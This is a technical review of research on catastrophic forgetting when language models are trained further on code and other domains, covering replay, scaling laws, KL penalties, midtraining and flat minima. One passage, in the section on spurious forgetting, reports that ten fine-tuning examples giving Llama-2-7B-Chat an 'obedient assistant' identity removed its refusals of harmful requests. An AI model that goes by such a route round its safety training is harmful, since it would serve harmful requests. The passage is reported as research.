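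These were weak coding models by current standards. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, the text-only models solved none. After the code phase, a single attempt succeeded about 0.2% of the time, and the dense and best mixture-of-experts models solved 13% and 15% of the problems given 200 attempts at each. Thérien and colleagues attribute a 3.6-point gap between two dense models on this benchmark to evaluation noise and variation between training runs, so differences of a point or two in average English accuracy should also be treated with some caution.

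### The German runs, with and without replay

Thérien and colleagues trained the same web-text models on 200 billion tokens of German without replay. They report 1.055 nats of forgetting in the best mixture-of-experts model, compared with 0.037 in a run where 40% of the tokens were replayed English.

The first figure is slightly wrong. The model's text loss rose by 1.032 nats, from 2.653 to 3.685. All five published figures for German without replay fit a baseline of 2.630, which is the text loss of the mixture-of-experts model trained jointly on text and code, so someone probably subtracted the wrong baseline. The error is larger for the dense model, whose published increase is 1.399 nats, compared with 1.147 when measured from its own baseline.

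With decayed baselines, forgetting in the best mixture-of-experts model was 1.103 nats without replay and 0.108 with it. The model's perplexity on English tripled from 13.2 to 39.8 without replay, but rose only to 14.7 with it. Replay also made the final loss on German worse, at 1.099 nats compared with 1.028 without it. This was partly because the total number of tokens stayed the same, so replay left room for only 120 billion tokens of German.

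There was no matching run on code. The only code condition in the published list of training conditions used 30% replay, and the figure for German may not apply to code. German web pages cover much the same subjects as English ones in similar kinds of sentences, so the model may learn to predict German words after English text. Code often appears in contexts that look nothing like an English article, and its comments and documentation give the model some training on English. Both differences might make code less damaging. However, the best mixture-of-experts model initially predicted code less well than German (3.715 nats against 3.370), so its weights may have had to change more to learn code. The runs with replay don't settle the question, because forgetting was similar (0.117 nats for code and 0.108 for German) but the share of replay was different.

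### Changes in routing

A mixture-of-experts model can also forget if its router stops sending English tokens to experts that still process English well. Thérien and colleagues checked for this by recording which experts processed 20 million tokens of held-out web text before and after the second phase.

Routing changed most in the first few layers and, to a lesser extent, in roughly the upper half of the network. In the German run without replay, the share of routing decisions that stayed the same was consistently 10 to 15 percentage points lower than in the run with 40% replay. The researchers also identified the expert that processed each vocabulary token most often before the second phase. The association between tokens and these experts weakened in the first five layers but hardly changed above them, even without replay.

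The routers did not collapse onto a few experts. When training switched to German, the models that relied on a penalty to spread tokens evenly became severely imbalanced but recovered within 500 steps. At the end of training, the load on English text was only slightly less even than before, except in the first layer of the model trained without replay. Models whose early routing changed more also forgot more, but this is a correlation across a handful of runs. The researchers did not restore the old routing decisions to test whether text loss recovered, so changes in the experts themselves may account for much of the forgetting.

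### Questions lost and gained by Qwen2.5-Coder

Released coding models are larger and were trained on much more data, but their developers rarely publish the loss on text before and after code training. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* compares Qwen2.5-Coder with the general Qwen2.5 models it came from on benchmark questions. Qwen2.5-Coder's developers included 20% text in the second phase of training, so this comparison also tests training on code mixed with ordinary text.

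Average accuracy is a poor measure of forgetting because gains on some questions can offset losses on others. The researchers instead counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the code phase and wrongly after it, and those it answered wrongly before and correctly after. The results are shares of questions, which can't be converted into nats.

Many of the questions were multiple choice, so some of the changes would be lucky guesses. Suppose that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options. If its accuracy is $a_{\text{before}}$ and later $a_{\text{after}}$, the expected share of questions that go from right to wrong by luck alone is

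$$\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}).$$

The first factor estimates how many of the original correct answers were guesses. With four options, there should be about one right guess for every three wrong ones. In an invented test of 100 such questions, the score falls from 80 to 70. Since 20 answers were wrong before training, about 6.7 of the correct ones were probably lucky guesses, and about 2 of those would become wrong by chance. If 15 answers went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, subtracting 2 from each count gives 13 lost and 3 gained, so the net loss is still 10.

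| Qwen2.5-Coder size | Lost (% of questions) | Gained (% of questions) | Net change (points) | Lost, as a share of what the model had known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6.8 | 5.1 | −1.7 | 13% |
| 7 billion | 7.6 | 6.2 | −1.4 | 13% |
| 14 billion | 8.0 | 4.2 | −3.8 | 11% |
| 32 billion | 6.4 | 5.1 | −1.3 | 9% |

The 7-billion-parameter model lost 7.6% of the questions, meaning it answered them correctly before training on code but not after. Its net score fell by only 1.4 points because it also gained questions it had previously got wrong. On common-sense questions, it lost 9.0% and gained 13.8%, so its average improved despite the losses. In subjects such as history, law and philosophy, all four models lost more than twice as many questions as they gained.

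The researchers conclude that larger models forget less. Larger models answered more questions correctly to start with, and the share of those correct answers that they lost falls steadily with size, from 13% to 9%. The losses do not fall steadily as a share of all questions.

Some of the lost answers reflect chance rather than a change in knowledge. The models generated their answers with some randomness, so a model that gives right and wrong answers similar probabilities may get a question right once and wrong the next time. The last round of training seems to have changed the reasoning model INTELLECT-2 very little, but the model lost 1.3% of questions and gained 1.4%. These figures give a rough idea of the noise, though the amount may differ for Qwen2.5-Coder.

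How much a model appears to forget also depends on the prompt. The figures in the table come from prompts that included worked examples. With a plain chat prompt, the coding models seemed to forget far more, partly because they responded to general-knowledge questions with code and put the answer inside it.

More specialised training was associated with larger losses. Qwen2.5-Math, which was trained further on mathematics, lost 12.9% of questions at 7 billion parameters, compared with 7.6% for the coding model of that size. Two Nemotron models trained on worked solutions to programming problems lost 17.7% at 7 billion parameters and 14.9% at 14 billion. However, they had started as chat models, and the researchers again found answers hidden in Python code, so some of the loss was a change in how the models responded.

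Averaging the weights of the general and coding models did not recover the lost answers. In the 7-billion-parameter pair, the merged models had moderate to large losses relative to the general model and also performed worse than the coding model. By contrast, the merged legal model that Thede and colleagues tested kept nearly all of its accuracy. The researchers suspect that the two Qwen models' weights had drifted too far apart.

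### Training on English about software

In *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, researchers trained 16 existing models on English text about code: GitHub issues, Stack Overflow posts, bug reports and abstracts of research papers. They masked the blocks of code, so the domain shift is much milder than in training on source code. They trained each model on 3.3 billion tokens, with no replay.

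The researchers then fine-tuned the models on SuperGLUE, a set of English comprehension tasks, and compared their scores with those of the original models after the same fine-tuning. The average score hardly changed, but scores for encoders and decoders moved in opposite directions. Decoders predict the next token, as most language models do, and encoders learn to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides.

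| Models | Average change in SuperGLUE score (points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Six general encoders | −3.1 | −5.6 to +0.1 |
| One encoder previously trained on code | +1.9 | |
| Six general decoders | +0.9 | −0.7 to +2.8 |
| Three decoders previously trained on code | +4.1 | +1.1 to +7.1 |

Size alone does not explain the difference. The two smallest decoders, with 124 million and 355 million parameters, were about as large as the encoders, but their scores rose by 0.1 and 2.8 points. The decoder results are more relevant to next-token prediction, and they show no sign of general forgetting from this kind of text. The test may miss some forgetting, because fine-tuning gives a model a chance to relearn what it needs for each task.

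Most of the changes were also too inconsistent across tasks to be conclusive. After 3.3 billion tokens, a statistical test showed a decisive loss in two encoders and a decisive gain in two decoders. Some results changed abruptly. ModernBERT large, an encoder, was 1.1 points above its original score after 2.9 billion tokens but 5.6 points below it after 3.3 billion. The researchers suggest that forgetting can set in quickly, but they used one random seed throughout and could not rule out an unlucky seed or a poor choice of training settings.

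### Returning to text after code

No published experiment at this scale seems to have trained a model on ordinary text, then code, then ordinary text again while measuring how fast its text loss recovered. Thérien and colleagues stopped after the code phase. Replaying earlier text kept text loss low during that phase, but those results don't show how quickly a model would recover after a long period without text.

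The closest results are for the three code decoders that were trained further on English text about software. StarCoder2 3B improved from 56.9 to 64.0 on SuperGLUE, a clear gain, and had already reached 64.0 after 348 million tokens. It had trained mostly on code from the start, so it had no earlier text phase whose losses it could recover.

Code Llama 7B is a better match because its developers made it by training Llama 2, a general model, on code. Its score rose from 60.6 to 64.7 after the extra training, although the statistical test was inconclusive. The researchers did not test Llama 2, so the extra training may have either restored an ability that Code Llama had lost or added one that Llama 2 never had.

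## What makes a model lose more or less?

A model tends to forget more text if it is small, trains on a lot of new data or uses a high learning rate. Replay, which mixes earlier text into the new training data, counteracts all three, and even 1% of earlier text helps a great deal. Forgetting also depends on the model's earlier training, so two models that predict text equally well can forget very different amounts when they train on the same code.

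### A formula for forgetting

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fitted a formula to 1,500 runs of fine-tuning, which is further training on a dataset much smaller than the original one. They trained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text. They then fine-tuned each model on 12 other kinds of data, including code from GitHub, using 300,000 to 30 million tokens of new data and up to 5% replay. They measured forgetting at the point where the model best predicted held-out data from the new domain. The formula is

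$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E .$$

$L_{\text{before}}$ and $L_{\text{after}}$ are the held-out losses on web text before and after fine-tuning, so their difference is the amount of forgetting. $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of distinct tokens in the new dataset, and $p$ is the fraction of the training mix that is replayed web text. The other five symbols are positive constants that the researchers fitted separately for each domain. $\beta$ sets how fast forgetting grows with the amount of new data, and $\alpha$ sets how fast it shrinks with model size. $B$ sets how much replay helps, $A$ sets the overall scale, and $E$ is a fixed amount added in every run.

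For GitHub code, $\alpha$ is 0.61, $\beta$ is 0.33, $A$ is 85, $B$ is 1,512 and $E$ is 0.05. Ten times as much code multiplies the middle term by 2.1, and ten times as many parameters divides it by 4.1.

In the formula, replay multiplies model size by $1+Bp$. For English Wikipedia, $B$ is 287, so with 1% replay ($p = 0.01$) the multiplier is about 3.9. The model then forgets as if it were nearly four times larger, which halves the middle term. For code, 1% replay has the same effect as making the model 16 times larger and divides the middle term by 5.5.

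The table shows the formula's predictions for fine-tuning on 30 million tokens of code. They are approximate because the published constants are rounded.

| Parameters | Forgetting without replay (nats) | Forgetting with 1% replay (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 334 million | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 1.27 billion | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Training on domains that differ more from web text causes more forgetting. For the 334-million-parameter model without replay, the formula predicts 0.09 nats of forgetting after training on Wikipedia and 0.43 after training on a set of mathematics problems, with code in between. With 1% replay, all three predictions fall to 0.07 or 0.08.

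Most of what remains at that point is $E$, which is 0.05 or 0.06 in every domain. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate. They fine-tuned at a constant rate higher than the rate at the end of pretraining, which undid some of the benefit of the earlier decay. By this explanation, $E$ isn't damage from code, because it would appear even if the models had trained on more web text instead.

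The researchers conclude that 1% replay prevents forgetting. That is roughly true of their larger models, but the smallest one would still lose 0.10 nats on top of $E$. The formula's average error for code is only 0.51% of the total loss, but for a model with a loss of 3 nats, that is 0.015 nats, or about a fifth of the 0.08 nats in the table.

When Bethune and colleagues fitted the formula only to models of up to 334 million parameters and datasets of up to 3 million tokens, it predicted the losses of the larger runs with an average error of 0.83%. The formula may also hold well beyond the range of those larger runs. It predicts forgetting of about 0.09 nats for the 571-million-parameter dense model that Thérien and colleagues trained on 140 billion tokens of code with 30% replay, and the measured value was 0.11. Some of that agreement must be luck, since the model was trained on over 4,000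 times more code than any run used to derive the formula. For the same model without replay, the formula would predict roughly 2 nats, but this estimate is much less reliable because the formula sets no upper limit on forgetting.

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) gave an earlier forgetting law, based on experiments with Llama 2 7B Chat, instruction data and news articles. Kalajdzievski trained the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Forgetting grew as a power of the number of trained weights and of the number of updates, plus a constant. It also rose almost linearly as the loss on the new data fell, whatever the size of the added matrices. Kalajdzievski concluded that neither stopping early nor training fewer weights can avoid forgetting, but did not test replay. In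 the runs by Bethune and colleagues, a little replay greatly reduced forgetting and hardly changed the loss on the new data.

### Spare capacity

Bethune and colleagues suspect that small models forget more because they have less room for a second domain. Marek and colleagues tested this idea by training two models of 6 million parameters, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a penalty for changing their predictions on earlier text. The model trained on fewer tokens improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, while the one trained on more could improve at either language only by getting worse at the other.

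The researchers' explanation is that the second model was nearly full. They cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a 6-million-parameter model can store only 1.5 to 3 megabytes in total. After 100 billion tokens of training, it has probably used most of that space, so it has to overwrite something to learn more.

Marek and colleagues then varied training length and model size separately. Among models of the same size, those trained for longer forgot more at the same final loss on Spanish. This alone is inconclusive, because longer training also gives a model more to lose. But larger models forgot less than smaller ones even when both started with the same loss on English.

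Large models are usually far from this limit. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 37 tokens per parameter, close to the 7 to 20 that make the best use of a given amount of training compute. Developers train small models on far more tokens per parameter, in some cases up to 60,000, to get good performance from a model that is cheap to run. Such a model may be a poor starting point for training on code, even if it predicts text very well for its size.

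### Learning rate

Marek and colleagues trained 6-million-parameter models at various learning rates until each reached a loss of 3.2 nats on English. They then fine-tuned each one at various rates until it reached a set loss on Spanish. A lower learning rate in fine-tuning and a higher one in the original training each reduced forgetting, with or without replay.

Once the learning rate for fine-tuning is low enough, halving it doubles the number of steps needed without improving retention. With replay, which mixes earlier text into each batch, the models could learn Spanish quickly at a high rate and still forget little.

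### Penalising changed predictions

Replay normally means training on old text in the same way as on new text. Marek and colleagues also tried a penalty that keeps the model's predictions on old text close to what they were before. The total loss is then

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda \sum_v p_{\text{old}}(v)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}(v)}{p_{\text{new}}(v)} .$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model, and $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability from the model in training. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree. If there were only two tokens and their probabilities moved from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence would be 0.09 nats. In training, the penalty is averaged over positions in the old text, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

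The old text can be generated by a frozen copy of the model. Ordinary replay and the KL penalty then change the weights in the same way on average. But the penalty's updates are less noisy, because it uses the frozen copy's probabilities for all possible next tokens, while ordinary replay uses only the token that was sampled.

One experiment compared several training methods on a 205-million-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and then fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting and worked well with both real and self-generated text. Ordinary replay led to slightly more forgetting. With LoRA, the model learned less mathematics and forgot more web text than with standard fine-tuning.

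In their largest experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. Llama's original training data are not public, so they tried two substitutes: data from a different open model, OLMo 3, and text that Llama generated itself. The chat model produced text much like its original training data when given only the marker that begins a document. The first three samples began as a clinical trial report, an account of Cinderella and a Python program.

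Standard fine-tuning on Verilog lowered the model's average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty prevented almost all of that drop with either substitute. Ordinary replay of the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this was because the model had to learn OLMo's data as another new domain, whereas the penalty only trained it to keep its old predictions on that data. The experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show how much the loss on ordinary text changed.

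### Introducing code earlier

A model may forget less text when trained on code if it has already seen some code. Developers often add specialised data to the general mix partway through training, a practice called midtraining. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, tested whether this reduces forgetting of earlier text. They trained one set of models on 128 billion tokens from C4, a corpus of web pages. For a second set, code made up 20% of the data from 12.6 billion tokens onwards. They then fine-tuned all the models on 5,000 examples of Python, with no replay, using five random seeds.

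The table gives held-out losses in nats per token after fine-tuning on Python.

| Parameters | Text loss, no earlier code | Text loss, 20% earlier code | Python loss, no earlier code | Python loss, 20% earlier code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6.152 | 6.032 | 2.656 | 2.504 |
| 160 million | 5.254 | 5.079 | 2.314 | 2.134 |
| 410 million | 5.032 | 4.608 | 2.151 | 1.971 |
| 1 billion | 3.075 | 3.070 | 2.174 | 1.888 |

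Models trained on code earlier ended up better at both text and Python. The gain on text was 0.42 nats at 410 million parameters but only 0.005 at 1 billion. In the 1-billion-parameter model, earlier training on mathematics preserved performance on text slightly better than earlier training on code did (3.057 nats), but it did not improve performance on Python.

These are final losses, so they do not directly measure forgetting. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on LIMA, a set of 1,000 instruction examples, which provides a rough baseline. Without earlier training on code, text loss after LIMA was 3.58 nats at 160 million parameters, 3.18 at 410 million and 2.90 at 1 billion. LIMA is unlikely to have improved the prediction of web text, so the Python examples probably raised text loss by at least about 1.7, 1.9 and 0.2 nats respectively.

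Much of that difference probably comes from the learning rate, which the researchers chose separately for each model. The 1-billion-parameter model used less than a quarter of the rate of the other two, so its size alone does not explain its better retention. The learning rate may also explain why the 410-million-parameter model forgot so much more than the formula of Bethune and colleagues predicts. It trained at about 12 times the rate they used for their 334-million-parameter model, for which the formula predicts 0.21 nats even with 30 million tokens of code.

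Liu and colleagues explain the benefit of earlier code with an upper bound on forgetting. For $K$ steps of plain gradient descent on code at a small enough learning rate $\eta$,

$$\text{forgetting} \le -\eta\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_{\text{text}}(\theta_k)\cdot g_{\text{code}}(\theta_k) \;+\; M\eta\,\big(L_{\text{code}}(\theta_0)-L_{\text{code}}^{*}\big).$$

$M$ is a limit on how sharply the text loss curves, $\theta_0$ is the model at the start of the code phase, and $L_{\text{code}}^{*}$ is the lowest code loss it could reach. The first term adds up the conflict between the text and code gradients at each step. The second term grows with the gap between the starting code loss and $L_{\text{code}}^{*}$. This gap limits the damage because every large gradient step that might raise the text loss also lowers the code loss, which cannot fall below $L_{\text{code}}^{*}$. A model that starts with a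 lower code loss therefore has a smaller bound. This does not prove that it will forget less, since actual forgetting can be well below the bound.

Code made up 20% of the earlier training mix in this experiment, or about 23 billion tokens, vastly more than the Python examples that followed. Liu and colleagues also tried switching entirely to code after 83 billion tokens of text. At 160 million parameters, text loss after the Python phase was then 5.369 nats, worse than with no earlier code. They conclude that it helps to keep general text in the mix, but the models that switched entirely were also trained on code later than the mixed models, and on about twice as much of it, so the mixture was not the only difference.

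Timing also mattered. When the researchers fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the 160-million-parameter run, the advantage on Python appeared soon after code entered the mix, but the advantage on text became clear only after about 42 billion tokens of training. If code entered the mix early, an 80% share of code gave the best final loss on Python, but at 105 billion tokens that share was much worse than 10%.

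In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) mixed data into early training from the domain they wanted the model to retain, whereas Liu and colleagues used data from the domain that training would end on. Feng and colleagues trained a 135-million-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then on texts about music, then on chemistry, with no code at any stage. In one comparison, every model saw each music text exactly once, either during the web-text phase or afterwards. Moving more of the music into the web-text phase made the model worse at music just after the music phase but better at it after chemistry.

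When the researchers instead trained every model on music until it stopped improving, the models did equally well at that stage whether or not music had been mixed into their earlier training. After the chemistry phase, the models with early exposure to music had forgotten less. In wider comparisons that included instruction data, early mixing also improved the combined retention of web text and specialist data.

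Feng and colleagues explain this with a simplified two-layer linear network, in which a feature that starts at zero stays at zero. If the first phase contains no music, the network builds no music-specific features and can learn music later only by changing features used for other text. With a little music in the first phase, it can build separate features, which training on chemistry doesn't change because chemistry never activates them. Real language models are much less tidy, but the same reasoning suggests why early code could help: a later code phase could then use code-specific features and disturb the shared ones less.

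### Flat minima

Another approach is to make the text model less sensitive to any later change in its weights. If training on code moves the weights by $\Delta$, and the text phase had nearly finished improving the text loss, then

$$\text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta = \tfrac12\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^{2}\,\kappa ,$$

where $H$ again holds the second derivatives of the text loss and $\kappa$ is the curvature of that loss in the direction of the move. A model in a flat minimum has low curvature around it, so its weights can move some distance before the text loss rises much.

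Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to look for flat minima. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favours weights for which nearby weights also have a low loss. Each update needs two gradient calculations, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

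In their main test, they trained models with 60 million parameters on 192 billion tokens of web text, using either SAM or AdamW, a standard optimiser. They then fine-tuned each model on up to 10 million tokens of code from StarCoder, without replay, at many learning rates. At the same loss on code, text loss had risen by 0.5 nats in the AdamW model and by 0.1 in the SAM model. SAM also reduced forgetting in models with 20 million and 150 million parameters, and its advantage grew with longer training on text.

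These results complicate the capacity explanation. The 60-million-parameter models trained on 3,200 tokens per parameter, so they should have had little spare capacity. Those trained with AdamW became more fragile as the text phase got longer, as the capacity explanation predicts, but models of the same size and text loss trained with SAM did not. At least some of the damage from long training therefore seems to come from the weights that AdamW produces rather than from a lack of capacity. Marek and colleagues acknowledge that they used model size and text loss as stand-ins for capacity and did not measure stored information directly.

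Watts and colleagues got similar benefits from two simpler changes to the text phase, a higher peak learning rate and a shorter final decay. Both improved the tradeoff between learning code and keeping text, even when they made the text model slightly worse before fine-tuning. A decay over the last 20% of training gave the lowest text loss before fine-tuning, but a decay over the last 5% gave the best tradeoff afterwards. The benefit of a higher peak rate agrees with Marek and colleagues' results for English and Spanish.

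The researchers checked whether curvature explained the improvement. SAM and higher peak learning rates both lowered the curvature in the direction that the weights moved during fine-tuning. In the code runs, the quadratic formula usually overestimated forgetting, especially when the weights had moved further. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to which model will forget less, but it gives poor estimates of how much a model will forget.

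Using SAM only during the final decay kept much of its benefit and required about 10% more computation. Watts and colleagues tried this on OLMo-2-1B, an existing model trained on 4 trillion tokens, by running SAM for a final 50 billion tokens. After fine-tuning on two mathematics datasets and one instruction dataset, the fall in average benchmark score was 22% to 35% smaller than with the standard optimiser. SAM did not reduce the fall after fine-tuning on music. They did not test code at this size, so the evidence for code comes only from models of up to 150 million parameters.

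### Aligning gradients and choosing what to replay

Some researchers have tried to get more from each old example by using more elaborate forms of replay. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes and colleagues (2025) combined replay with a method that encourages the gradients of different batches to point in similar directions. They trained models with 99 million to 6 billion parameters on English, then French, then German, using 100 billion tokens of each language and no code.

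Their method, called Reptile, looks back every 500 batches at where the weights were and keeps only a tenth of the change since then:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta_{\text{earlier}} + 0.1\,(\theta_{\text{now}} - \theta_{\text{earlier}}).$$

Earlier theoretical work showed that repeating this step favours weights for which an update on one batch also helps the others. If the batches contain both old and new text, this should reduce interference between the two. The step adds almost no computation. It also shortens the distance the weights move, which could reduce forgetting even if updates on one batch don't help the others.

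In the 560-million-parameter model, average loss over all three languages ended at about 3.3 nats without replay and 3.0 with 50% replay. On three English benchmarks, the model averaged 66.4 with 25% replay, 65.4 with Reptile alone and 67.5 with both. A model trained on all three languages together scored 67.3. Combining replay and Reptile did not substantially raise the average score at 1 billion parameters. At 6 billion, the combination scored 76.8, compared with 72.6 for joint training, which Abbes and colleagues found unexpected.

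Fixed replay trains equally on text that the model remembers well and text that it is forgetting. Thede and colleagues developed Replay on Demand, which prioritises the old examples whose loss has risen most. At each step, the method scores twice as many examples as it needs, old and new together, and trains on the half with the highest scores. A new example's score is the model's current loss on it minus that of a specialist model already trained on the new domain, which is roughly how much there is left to learn.

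Replay can be increased as the model starts to forget. Training then begins almost entirely on new data, because nothing has been forgotten yet. When Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 was trained on legal text this way, forgetting was 0.071 nats, compared with 0.125 nats when replay was fixed at 10%, at the same loss on legal text. Benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 4.9 points instead of 6.7.

Replay on Demand also directed more replay to the kinds of text the model forgot most. If the model in the German runs forgot one category of text by 0.10 nats more than another without replay, the gap would still be about 0.09 nats with a fixed replay share of 17%. It would be about 0.04 nats with Replay on Demand, which ended up using 24% replay. Nobody seems to have tried the method when training on source code, where it might show which kinds of ordinary text are damaged most, at least as far as loss measures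 the damage.

### What replay costs

Replay requires text like that in the model's original training data. The model's developer has this text, but outsiders usually don't, because most developers who release a model keep its training data private. In the Verilog experiment, substitute text did harm with ordinary replay but worked well with a KL penalty. Having the model generate the text avoids the need for the original data but takes computation. The KL penalty also takes computation, because it requires running a frozen copy of the model alongside the one in training.

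The amount of old text can be very small. In one of the 1% runs by Bethune and colleagues, the model had trained on only about 600,000 tokens of old text when it reached its best loss on the new domain. But longer training should include more old text. When they limited the old text and fine-tuned on a large new dataset, the model trained on the same old passages many times and began to memorise them, and its loss on other web text rose.

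If a fraction $r$ of each batch is replayed old text, training on a given amount of new data takes $1/(1-r)$ times as much computation. That is 1% more for 1% replay, 33% more for 25% and 100% more for 50%. Abbes and colleagues found that replaying 25% old text was a better use of computation than training a larger model, but that going from 25% to 50% was not.

Replay on Demand uses more computation than its replay share implies. Developers first have to train the specialist model. The method also scores two examples for every one it trains on, and scoring an example takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so each step takes roughly two-thirds more computation. Thede and colleagues matched their methods by the number of tokens trained on, so fixed replay used less computation in their comparison.

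Replay can also limit what the model learns from the new data. Bethune and colleagues found little sign of this at shares of up to 5%, although models took more steps to reach their best loss. When new data were scarce, a little replay improved the result by slowing memorisation. At the larger shares that Thede and colleagues tested, more replay meant less forgetting but also less learning of German and legal text. Limiting forgetting reduced new learning most in the nearly full models that Marek and colleagues trained. With a strong KL penalty, some had not reached the target loss on Spanish after 100 passes through the data, and with a weak one they reached it but forgot a great deal of English.

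## Is the earlier text erased or only hard to reach?

When text loss rises after training on code, the new training may have overwritten what the model learned from text, or the weights may still hold that information while the model no longer uses it to make predictions. In small experiments with invented facts and artificial grammars, models quickly stop using what they learned earlier, but the information disappears from the weights only much later.

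Average loss cannot show whether the earlier text is erased or only hard to reach. Suppose that after a code phase, a model gives each word in English sentences 0.64 times its old probability and moves the other 36% to brackets and indentation. Its loss on English words rises by −ln 0.64, or 0.45 nats, the same as in the invented run described earlier. The ratios between the English words' probabilities are unchanged, so lowering the scores of the code tokens would undo the damage. The loss could also rise by 0.45 nats because the model could no longer predict which English word fits, and then no simple correction would help.

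| Test | If the information has gone | If the model only fails to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the inner layers | A simple classifier cannot read it from the hidden vectors | The classifier can read it |
| Different prompt | No wording brings it back | Some wording may bring it back |
| Relearning | As slow as in a model that never learned it | Much faster |
| Retraining on part of the old material | Only that part improves | The rest improves too |

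A failed prompt is weak evidence that the earlier text was erased, because another prompt might have worked, as one did with Qwen2.5-Coder. A successful probe can overstate what the model can recall, because a classifier may find information that the model cannot use.

### Recovering facts about invented people

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* trained a language model from scratch on facts about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers. The model's first task was to answer questions about the same people, which taught it a question format but no new facts. The second task used the same kinds of question about 20,000 unfamiliar people, so the model had to learn new facts.

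Accuracy on the first task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of training on the second, then rose slowly to 20%. To test whether the facts had survived, the researchers took checkpoints from throughout training, retrained each on half of the first task's questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on that other half was close to 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps of the second task, and still 96% at the end of it. Learning one invented person's birthday doesn't help the model guess another's, so it must have kept those answers in its weights.

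The researchers call this forgetting spurious because the model had lost task alignment, their term for the ability to apply its knowledge to the task, but had kept the knowledge itself. Their analysis of the weights supports this. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as training on the first task had, which suggests that those steps were undoing that training. Later steps changed the weights in quite different directions.

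Even "spurious" forgetting does harm, since the model still answered nine out of ten questions wrongly. Retraining on half of the old questions is also a lot. The researchers give another example that needed less retraining. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every harmful request in a standard test until they trained it on ten examples that changed its identity to an obedient assistant, after which it refused none. Training on ten refusals brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than the biographies, because a model with no safety training might also learn to refuse from ten examples.

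### Why old facts can vanish together and return

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* proposes a mechanism for the sudden loss. The researchers trained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people. They gave groups A and B different halves of the possible answers to each question, so the two groups came from different cities, for example. They then trained the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

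Recall of group A's facts collapsed, partly recovered while training continued on the new people alone, and then slowly declined. At the lowest point, the model recalled 12% of group A's facts. But for 86% of group A's facts, the right city still scored highest among the cities in group A's half. The model had mostly kept its knowledge of which city went with which person, but favoured the wrong set of cities. When the new people's cities came from both halves, recall declined slowly without collapsing.

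The researchers explain the collapse with a simplified two-layer network. Questions about different people's home towns share most of their wording, so the network's inputs for them overlap. If $h_a$ is the hidden vector for an old fact $a$, then early in training on new facts

$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta},$$

where $\alpha$ is the typical overlap between the inputs for two facts, and $\bar{\delta}$ is the average gradient of the new facts' loss with respect to their hidden vectors. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact. All the old vectors therefore shift together towards the new answers, while the differences between them, which identify the individual facts, hardly change.

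The recovery depends on normalisation, a step in which a transformer rescales each hidden vector to a standard length. As the shared part of a vector grows, normalisation shrinks the part specific to each fact. At first this lowers the loss on the new facts, because the network's specific predictions about them are wrong. Once those predictions are right, shrinking them raises the loss, so further training reverses the shift and the old facts become readable again. In the simplified network, removing normalisation made the collapse permanent.

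Smaller changes specific to each old fact accumulate throughout and cause the slow decline. To separate the two effects in a transformer with feedforward layers, the researchers subtracted the average change in the old facts' scores. This raised recall of group A from its low of 53% to 99%.

They then tested OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model, on 422 real facts that it had mostly answered correctly. They fine-tuned it without replay, either on facts about invented people or on facts about real products and their manufacturers. At intervals they removed from each weight matrix the single direction that accounted for most of its change since fine-tuning began, tested the edited model, and restored the weights before continuing fine-tuning.

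| New facts | Fine-tuning steps | Old facts recalled | Old facts recalled after the edit | New facts recalled | New facts recalled after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Recall of the old facts was 87% before fine-tuning. Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. The edit also removed some of the new learning, but it left recall of the old facts higher than returning to an earlier point in training would have. With real products, the edited model at 400 steps recalled 79% of the old facts, while the unedited model recalled 72% at the point where it had learned the same number of new facts as the edited model.

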